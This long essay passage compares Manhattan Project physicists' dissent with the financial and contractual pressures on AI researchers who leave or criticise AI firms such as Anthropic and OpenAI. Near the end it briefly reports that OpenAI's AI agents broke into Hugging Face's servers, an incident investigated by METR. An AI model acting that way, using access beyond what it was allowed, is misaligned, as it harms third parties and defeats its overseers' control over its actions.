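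Unvested shares penalise leaving. In the example, the cost of resigning falls to zero over four years, but companies often make further grants, so in practice it may never get that low. The cost can also rise as a grant vests if the share price climbs fast enough. If the price had gone up tenfold by month 24, resigning would cost $24 million, five times what the whole grant was worth at the start. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, whose valuation went from $58 billion in spring 2025 to more than $1 trillion at the listing. Unvested shares can also discourage employees from voicing criticism if they think the company would dismiss them for it.

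A researcher who resigns keeps the vested shares, so leaving does not carry the same penalty. But a researcher who holds them loses money by saying anything that lowers their price, both before and after resigning. For most people this loss is probably small, because one employee's criticism will rarely move the price of a company worth a trillion dollars. A 0.1% fall would cost someone with $44 million in shares $44,000. Evidence of a serious danger could cost far more, because it might bring new regulation or drive away customers.

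A fall in Anthropic's share price would also cost the researcher's colleagues money. A 10% drop from the listing price would take about $24 billion off the value of staff awards. Administrative staff would be affected too. A 2024 advertisement for a job that involved keeping diaries and processing expenses described equity as an important part of the pay. A researcher thinking of speaking out may worry more about colleagues' losses than their own, though this is a guess that the figures in the filings cannot confirm.

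Sold shares penalise neither leaving nor speaking. The money stays in the researcher's bank account whatever happens to the company.

### Can wealth free a dissenter?

Wealth could make AI researchers more likely to object once they have sold their shares. The researcher with $2.4 million in cash could live without a salary for years, pay a lawyer, or take a job at a university or charity for much lower pay. An established physicist at Los Alamos had a professorship to go back to. A 28-year-old AI researcher may have no such post, but savings can provide some of the same security.

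A listing gives many people this kind of freedom at about the same time. An employee with the average Anthropic stake, fully vested, could have sold about $4.4 million of it on the first day. That morning, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* how the new wealth would affect the company's ability to keep its staff. A wave of departures would be hard to interpret, because some people would be leaving over doubts they could now afford to act on, and others to retire or start companies.

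Employers tend to see share sales as a way of keeping people. Wilson, writing for personnel managers, explains that staff grow frustrated when they hold valuable shares they cannot sell, and that tender offers ease this frustration. This is compatible with the argument that cash frees dissenters, because being able to sell removes one common reason for leaving but also helps anyone with another reason afford to leave. It is not known which effect is larger among researchers with moral doubts, because the figures on share sales do not record why anyone stayed or left.

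Paper wealth gives much less freedom than cash, and it can shrink. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, leaving employees who had kept theirs worse off. The employees most confident in their company are presumably the most likely to keep their shares. If so, the cash goes disproportionately to people who already had doubts, at least about the share price, while confident employees keep a large financial stake in the company's success.

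### What the firms say about motive

Anthropic's leaders have worried publicly and privately about how this money affects employees. Dario Amodei has reportedly expressed concern that such large rewards could make it harder to keep those who care about the company's mission. According to an Axios report that Fore cites, Anthropic now asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered honestly that they "would not be happy".

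The question probably keeps out a few people who care only about money, but it is a weak test of what someone would do later. Candidates own no shares yet, so they lose nothing by giving an unselfish answer, and some pay more than $4,000 for private coaching on how to get hired. The question is also about accepting a decision that the company has already made. It does not cover the much harder position of an employee who thinks Anthropic should stop but whose leaders disagree.

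Anthropic can hardly avoid attracting people who want to be rich. Its filing describes competition for staff as "exceptionally intense", and if the company paid much less than OpenAI, Google and Meta, it would lose many of the researchers it wants, including some who joined out of concern for safety.

The leaders' own stakes differ. Sam Altman owned no equity in OpenAI as of February 2026, although he had a fortune of about $3 billion, partly from other investments. Amodei and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, but until they do, their wealth and their planned donations both depend on the share price. If Anthropic made the decision it describes to candidates, the seven of them would lose about $139 billion at the listing price. A researcher who urged them to make that decision would be asking them to sacrifice this wealth and the savings of most of the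 researcher's colleagues.

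## How did physicists object, leave or change their minds?

Secrecy, military authority and the pressure to finish before the enemy did hindered physicists who objected to the atomic bomb, but none of them was asking colleagues to give up a fortune. A few physicists avoided all three obstacles by declining to join the project.

### Refusals and a condition

Lise Meitner and Max Born refused to work on the bomb, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*. Meitner probably gave up more by refusing. She had helped to explain fission, had fled Berlin in 1938 and was working in Stockholm with little equipment and few allies. Joining the British team would have let her leave, whereas Born had a professorship in Edinburgh. They were not officially punished, but they had no say in what the project did.

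I. I. Rabi declined to become Oppenheimer's deputy but still helped with the bomb as a visiting adviser at Los Alamos. He told Oppenheimer that he did not want a weapon of mass destruction to be the culmination of three centuries of physics. He also thought radar mattered more to winning the war, and he kept his job at the radar laboratory in Massachusetts.

Arthur Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, asked James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning refugee from Germany, to head its chemistry division. Franck agreed on one condition, according to his grandson, von Hippel (2010), in *James Franck*. If the bomb became ready for use and no other country had developed one first, Franck must be allowed to give his views to someone at the highest level of government.

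He had reason to be careful. In the First World War he had served in the German unit that brought chlorine gas to the battlefield and came to regret it deeply, as the political scientist John Mark Hansen recounts in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*. When the Nazis dismissed Jewish professors in 1933, the law exempted war veterans like Franck, but he gave up his post at Göttingen in public protest. Forty-two of the university's lecturers signed a letter likening his resignation to sabotage. In Chicago, he set his condition when Compton wanted something from him, and it secured his right to object later.

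### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project and then left. He had begun research on a bomb in Liverpool in 1939. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb if he had one. Rotblat reached Los Alamos with the British mission in January 1944. The size of the American effort soon made him doubt that Germany could match it.

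In March 1944 Rotblat was lodging with James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, when General Groves came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, Rotblat calls this "a disagreeable shock", because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. Niels Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, added to his unease by talking about a future arms race between East and West. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to go home.

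Rotblat asked Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, for permission to leave. Chadwick did not share Rotblat's reasons and feared trouble with the Americans, but he took the request to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who had to approve it. The intelligence chief produced a thick file. According to the file, Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb.

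The file contained what Rotblat called "a grain of truth". He had been visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. He later said she was a young woman in distress whom he was trying to help. Agents had followed him for months, but they had invented conversations and given them dates, and he could show that he had been elsewhere on those dates. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless.

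He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. On the way, a box containing his research notes and letters vanished from a train between Washington and New York. Some people suspect that the security chief took it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

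Rotblat was forbidden to explain why he left, which probably limited the effect of his departure more than the file did. A colleague with similar doubts could not learn that someone had acted on them. The ban also weakens the common claim that he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Officially, he left for family reasons, and his moral reason became widely known because he wrote about it 40 years later. Anyone else who left for moral reasons under the same ban and never wrote about it would not be counted.

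Rotblat talked with colleagues about why they stayed, both before he announced his decision to leave and long afterwards. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peacetime. Some agreed that the work should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared that taking a stand alone would harm their careers.

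Rotblat thought all of these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used. This was his impression, given without names or numbers, and he had made the opposite choice. But it suggests that ambition could keep a doubter working on a project that offered no shares.

### How simple was his decision?

Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". The article does not explain the complications, though several other facts also suggest there were some.

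Rotblat's cover story was partly true, as he told the historian Martin Sherwin in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989. His wife, Tola, had last written to him in December 1939. He intended to return to Poland after the war, so he had refused British citizenship, which was a condition of joining the British team. Groves made an exception for him. In March 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered Tola.

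Rotblat also had useful work to return to. Chadwick wrote that there were "very obvious advantages" in having him back in Liverpool, where the physics department was depleted and nobody in England had more experience than he did with the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. As a member of the British mission, Rotblat was outside the American draft and answered to Chadwick, a friend who was prepared to help him.

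Rotblat's memory may not have been exact. In 1985 he recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to defeat the Soviets, but in 1989 he recalled Groves calling this one of its purposes. Sherwin was surprised to hear that Chadwick had brought the news about Germany in October 1944, before Allied investigators had direct evidence. Rotblat was certain of the date, and Chadwick did see high-level intelligence. Rotblat had avoided the subject for years and wrote the memoir only when the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him.

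This suggests that he could act on his moral reason more easily than an American of 25 with a draft deferment, not that he invented it. His career in nuclear physics survived, and he rebuilt the Liverpool department and helped to plan a large new accelerator. He faced the clearest professional penalty when he left nuclear physics too. In 1949 he applied for a post in medical physics at a London hospital. Chadwick told him that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, but would never be elected if he took the job. The Society elected him in 1995, when he was 86.

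### Robert Wilson's meeting

At Los Alamos Rotblat had worked in the cyclotron group led by Robert Wilson, a former pacifist then about 30. Early in 1945 Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb. Oppenheimer called him in and warned that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. Wilson tells the story in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982.

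About 20 people gathered in a cold building at the edge of the site and asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and argued that if they did not know about the bomb, they would design a peace unsuited to a world that had it. The scientists also suspected that the military would try to keep the weapon secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it dramatically. They left in general agreement that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it.

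Wilson kept his position and describes no punishment. Unlike most dissenters, he was able to raise his objection in person with the head of the laboratory, Oppenheimer. But Oppenheimer gave the doubters a new reason to continue, and that reason soon ceased to apply. The delegates opened their conference on 25 April and signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, nearly three weeks before the Trinity test. There is no sign that the group met again to reconsider.

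### The Franck Report

The Chicago scientists had largely finished their main work by the end of 1944 and had begun to discuss what nuclear energy would mean after the war. On 2 June 1945 Compton told his staff about the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. His briefing set off a burst of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Compton appointed six panels on postwar questions and put Franck in charge of the one on social and political implications.

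Seven committee members signed *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), including Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, who did much of the writing. They appealed more to national interest than to the rights of Japanese civilians. They warned that a surprise attack would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and spoil the chances of an agreement to control the weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb over an uninhabited area instead. In a draft of 5 June, Franck estimated that America's lead would last only a few years. He also thought the bomb would probably not be needed to defeat Japan.

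Compton and Franck took the report to Washington. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was out of town, so they left it for him with a covering note by Compton. In the note, Compton complained that the committee had not given enough weight to the lives the bomb might save. Byers (2002) argues in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that Compton was wrong to say the committee had overlooked this, and that he seems to have wanted to blunt the report's effect.

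On 16 June four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, told the Interim Committee that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee had already agreed on 1 June to recommend that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Compton apparently did not tell his staff, so Franck's panel was arguing against the recommendation without knowing that the committee had made it.

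Franck's condition for joining therefore got him as far as Stimson's office, but he did not get a hearing. Rabinowitch remembered waiting for a reply and feeling that they might as well have dropped the report into Lake Michigan. Serving on the panel did not automatically ruin a career, since Seaborg became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1961. The public could not read the report until the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it on 1 May 1946, as MR Online notes, and censors had removed some passages.

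### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, had section chiefs show the options to their groups, and each member put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
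|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
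| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, with 69 votes, was the most ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a blast over empty land or an attack on a naval base with thousands of people in it. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who administered the project for the Army, added these votes to the 23 for the option above and later wrote that 61% of the scientists favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* added them to the 39 for the option below and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and a new chance for Japan to surrender. Both sums are correct, but only 13% of the voters chose an option that ruled out military use.

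### Szilard's petition

Szilard wanted scientists to object openly and on moral grounds. His first petition asked President Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It collected 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the note accompanying Szilard's text in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. That was about three times the 19 people who chose to rule out military use in Daniels's poll. Some may have signed the petition because "present phase" left room for a later attack, or may have preferred a compromise when the poll offered one.

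Szilard did not submit this version. He rewrote it to win more support, and 70 people in Chicago, including him, signed the result, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. They explained that they had worked on the bomb because they feared Germany would attack America with one, and that Germany's defeat had removed that danger. Szilard had helped to start the project in 1939 and changed his position after the danger had passed.

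At least 20 of the petition's 70 signers held junior or research assistant posts, and two were soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment, who could not have resigned. Most of Franck's panel did not sign. The exceptions were Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a medical doctor. Franck and Rabinowitch thought the petition would undercut the panel's report.

Szilard also sent copies of his petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. He reminded colleagues in his covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*) that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' crimes. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, carried a copy to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until the Army stopped it on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb existed. By then 67 people had signed their own version, which asked for a demonstration of the bomb. Gest, who was one of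 them, counts about 152 signatures on three petitions in the archives in his memoir, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*.

The petition made no progress at Los Alamos. Edward Teller considered circulating it, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics of that kind. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) quotes a later interview in which Teller said he was ashamed to have let Oppenheimer talk him out of it. Gest cites Sherwin's contrary view that Teller may have agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

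Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the signed petition through official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton. Compton sent it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July and recommended forwarding it to the president, "with the proper comments". Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, a week after the Army had issued the order to use the bombs. Truman was still abroad, and an official in Stimson's office put the petition in a secret file. The reason, according to a 1946 War Department memorandum, was that the question had been settled and the scientists had already had an adequate chance to express their views, through the panel that included Oppenheimer and Compton.

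Szilard wanted scientists to be on record as opposing the decision, though he had not expected to change it. When he tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it classified as secret. An officer told Szilard that this was probably to stop readers from concluding that there had been dissension on the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958.

### What did signing cost?

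Groves was looking for a way to act against Szilard while the petition was circulating. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. If Szilard had disclosed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had refused to answer a question because he now worked for the American government (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

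Someone in the Manhattan District later drew up two lists of the Chicago signers, labelled each signer "Important" or "Not Important", and noted when many of them had left the project. The researcher Gene Dannen, who published the names, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The lists do not prove this, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for sorting petitioners by importance.

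According to the museum's account of the petition, few signers continued in weapons work. Many could not get a security clearance, the official permission to see secret information, and others did not want to make weapons. The account gives no numbers for either group, so it is unclear how many signers were penalized. Not all of them were. Wigner became research director at Oak Ridge in 1946, and Larned Asprey, one of the two soldiers, later spent decades as a chemist at Los Alamos.

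### Why Chicago and not Los Alamos?

The usual explanation for the dissent at Chicago is that the scientists there had time to think. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) says they also had more distance from the work than people at the other sites. At Los Alamos, the pressure kept rising until the test. According to Byers, Richard Feynman told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush to finish, he forgot to think about why he had joined.

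Yet people at Los Alamos did find time for politics. Rotblat remembered evening discussions, usually with 20 or 25 people, on subjects such as whether to divide Germany after the war. They tended to avoid the subject of the bomb, and a lack of time cannot explain why.

Isolation is also only a partial explanation. The Army suddenly banned telephone calls between Los Alamos and the other sites in the summer of 1945, but Wilson travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier. He heard people there discussing a demonstration and passed the news on when he returned, though he did not hear about the Franck Report. Oak Ridge was also a guarded Army reservation, yet its scientists collected dozens of signatures. In Chicago, the younger scientists organised seminars even though the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

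The clearest difference is in how the two directors treated dissent. Compton disagreed with the dissenters, but he appointed the panels, ordered the poll, took Franck to Washington and forwarded the petition. Oppenheimer warned Wilson against holding his meeting, steered the discussion when it took place and dissuaded Teller from circulating the petition. He was also unusually persuasive, and Wilson recalled feeling taller in his presence. Many of the staff at Los Alamos revered Oppenheimer, so a physicist there who wanted to object had to disappoint him.

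Workload probably explains why dissent started earlier in Chicago, and leadership probably explains why so little of it was put in writing at Los Alamos. Nobody polled the staff there, so the number who privately disagreed is unknown. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at the laboratory, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but believed the military had already decided.

### After Hiroshima

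The bombings changed some scientists' minds about their own work. Rotblat resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to apply physics to medicine. Wilson returned to pacifism and refused any job that required a security clearance, as Atomic Archive's *Robert Wilson* records. He still went on to build and direct Fermilab, one of the world's leading particle physics laboratories.

It also became much easier to object. The government published an official account of the project within days of Hiroshima, so scientists could at last say in public what they had worked on. They were famous, and universities were competing to hire them. As before, they had no shares to lose. In Clark, Golder and Golder's terms, they could now make a credible threat to leave, and the government still needed nuclear scientists.

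Scientists at Los Alamos organised almost at once, forming an association at the end of August 1945 that called for international control of atomic energy. When the War Department held up the association's first statement, Wilson rewrote it and posted it to *The New York Times* himself, in breach of security rules. Chicago and Oak Ridge also had associations, and by November the groups had joined in a national federation.

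Their first large campaign was against the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft and which reached Congress in early October. It would have allowed serving military officers to run atomic energy and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House committee planned to finish with it after one day of hearings. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who had advised on using the bomb, endorsed the bill, which again put the younger scientists at odds with them. This time they could bypass the three men by lecturing, writing articles and lobbying in Washington, and Truman withdrew his support.

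In August 1946 Truman signed a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. The scientists were not the only people who wanted civilian control, but it was their movement's clearest success. Unlike the petitioners of July 1945, they had a public audience, several months to make their case and an undecided Congress.

The Act was a victory, but it kept atomic information under strict secrecy and required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people who wanted access to it. A civilian agency now decided which scientists could work on nuclear weapons or advise on them.

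### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

Oppenheimer had discouraged dissent during the war. Afterwards he became the government's most influential adviser on atomic weapons, and in October 1949 the committee he chaired advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Oppenheimer later made enemies in the Air Force by supporting smaller battlefield weapons over its plans for strategic bombing. Wilson thought this quarrel was at least as important to what followed as the advice on the hydrogen bomb.

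In November 1953 a former congressional aide wrote that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The New York Review of Books notes that the letter contained nothing new, but that the government now applied much stricter standards for clearance. The officials who had cleared him before knew well of his left-wing friendships of the 1930s. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December and held a hearing the following spring, where its lawyers questioned him about his past and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June 1954 the commissioners agreed by four votes to one.

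Oppenheimer lost his access to secrets, and with it his influence on nuclear policy, and was publicly humiliated. He kept his salary and academic position as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and his consulting contract had been due to expire the day after the commission's decision. In the Atomic Photographers Guild's *Robert Julius Oppenheimer* (2023), Richard Rhodes judges that the hearing condemned him to "internal exile" and destroyed him. Wilson, who had fallen out with Oppenheimer over the latter's Cold War advice, made peace with him afterwards. He found Oppenheimer very disappointed but not lost, and thought he had become more like his old self once he was free of official responsibility. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the commission's decision.

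Wilson believed the case had also made honest scientific advice dangerous for other advisers, because officials could now treat an unwelcome recommendation as evidence of disloyalty. His colleagues were outraged, and many threatened to act. By his account, though, scientists did not resign their advisory posts in protest, and others moved in at once to fill the gap Oppenheimer had left.

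## What does it cost to leave or criticise an AI firm?

An AI firm can dismiss a critic, keep their unvested shares and hold them to a confidentiality agreement. Until May 2024 OpenAI also claimed a power over vested shares, which it gave up only after a departing researcher refused its terms. But no AI firm can shut a critic out of a whole field, as the US government shut Oppenheimer out of nuclear policy.

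### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. He joined Google in 2013, when it paid $44 million for a small company he had founded with two of his students. He resigned ten years later, at 75, and told The New York Times in May 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work. He had long assumed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed it.

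The newspaper implied that Hinton had left Google to criticise it. He replied the same day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. As far as anyone knows, no contract had stopped him from speaking. He seems to have felt that people on a company's payroll should be careful what they say about its business, an obstacle that would remain even if every firm dropped its restrictive contracts.

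Hinton lost little by leaving Google, but few AI researchers are in his position. He was past the usual retirement age, could sell his Google shares on the open market, and was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responded only that the company remained committed to a responsible approach. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in physics.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

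Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly once it was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May:

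- A departing employee had to sign a general release, normally within 60 days, or risk losing their vested equity.
- The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI.
- It also barred the employee from revealing that they had made this promise.
- OpenAI could exclude former staff from tender offers, which might leave them with shares they could not sell.

In the earlier example of a $4.8 million grant, a researcher who resigned after 24 months lost $2.4 million in unvested shares. Under OpenAI's terms, a researcher who wanted to remain free to criticise the company would also have risked the $1.2 million in vested shares they had not yet sold.

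Kokotajlo refused to sign. His stake was worth about $1.7 million, which he put at 85% of his family's wealth. He could have kept it by staying silent, so his refusal is unusually good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right about OpenAI.

The day after Piper's first report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days, OpenAI released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It also told them that it would not cancel their vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

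OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but it could still have kept former employees quiet. Those who signed could not explain their silence, much as Rotblat could not tell his colleagues at Los Alamos why he was leaving. Nobody knows how many would otherwise have spoken out.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four things:

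1. An end to agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk, and to financial retaliation for such criticism.
2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture in which staff can criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

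The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of AI's dangers were not illegal. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, less than two weeks after the company had dropped its threat to cancel vested equity. Presumably they feared for their jobs. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

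Kokotajlo later described subtler pressure on people who stayed at OpenAI. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not comment. Kokotajlo had already left, so his account may partly reflect what friends inside the company told him.

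### Sharma cannot share his evidence

Mrinank Sharma led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic. He left on 9 February 2026, after two years there, and hoped to study poetry. He had studied why AI models flatter their users and had helped to build defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his resignation letter, which he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril", and not only from AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values, both in himself and inside the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

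In the letter, Sharma praises his colleagues warmly and does not name any decision by Anthropic that he thought wrong. He explains in a footnote that he had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about transparency and accountability inside the company. He would have liked to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him.

Anthropic could let Sharma criticise it and still keep the public from learning what he was criticising. Most companies have confidentiality agreements, and an AI firm has good reasons for them, since its documents may help a rival or a hacker. But a reader of Sharma's letter cannot tell whether the pressures it mentions were serious or just the ordinary compromises of a fast-growing business.

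Two women who left OpenAI objected to things the public could already see. Neither had to disclose a secret to make her case, so outsiders could at least argue about the complaints on their merits. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported her fear that the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work, left in March over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. She said publicly that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and weapons that kill without human authorisation, deserved more deliberation than they had received. In a statement to NPR (2026), OpenAI said the agreement ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

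### Coxon leaves two months early

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. His post had more than 115 million views within days.

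New employees at Anthropic must stay six months before any shares vest. "I left before any of my equity vested," Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report, and he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He would have reached six months in early November, two months after he left and shortly before the company went public. If his grant vested over the usual four years, an eighth of it would have vested then. The size of his grant is not public, but an eighth of a $4.8 million grant, for example, would be $600,000.

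Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to keep quiet, because a public turn against AI would hurt OpenAI as well as Anthropic, its main rival. He spoke anyway. He criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, which counts against the suspicion that he wanted to damage a rival to benefit his shares. The shares may also have made it easier to leave. Former employees could sell in OpenAI's August share sale, though he has not said whether he did.

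Some sceptics see talk of extinction as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful, as Huamani (2026) notes in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt. The suspicion is more plausible for a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares than for someone who had just given up his own, although a person can sincerely hold a belief that also helps the company's marketing.

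He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which makes it harder to treat him as a witness to misconduct. He was worried about what would happen later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on.

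Coxon forecast how companies behave in a race, and outsiders can judge that forecast almost as well as he can. He did not expose hidden wrongdoing, although Axios called him a whistleblower. Huamani received no immediate reply from either firm, though Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

### Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson's complaint was more about the daily work. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches over three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted AI laboratories to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human errors, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch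 reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture and thought new rules alone would not fix it.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Some recent evidence supported this. In the weeks before the essay, it had cancelled a model over problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced ones. But it did so after its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson had criticised this approach, in which OpenAI expected to notice problems and fix them as they arose.

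Robinson probably gave up less than Coxon. After three and a half years, most of a four-year grant would have vested, and he may have sold some of it in OpenAI's August share sale. Yet he was the better-informed witness, because he left with direct knowledge of a dozen launches, whereas Coxon had seen only four months of Anthropic's work.

### OpenAI fires three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). According to press reports, they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. Some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report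 cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

The researchers gave a different account about a week later. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for the investigation. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

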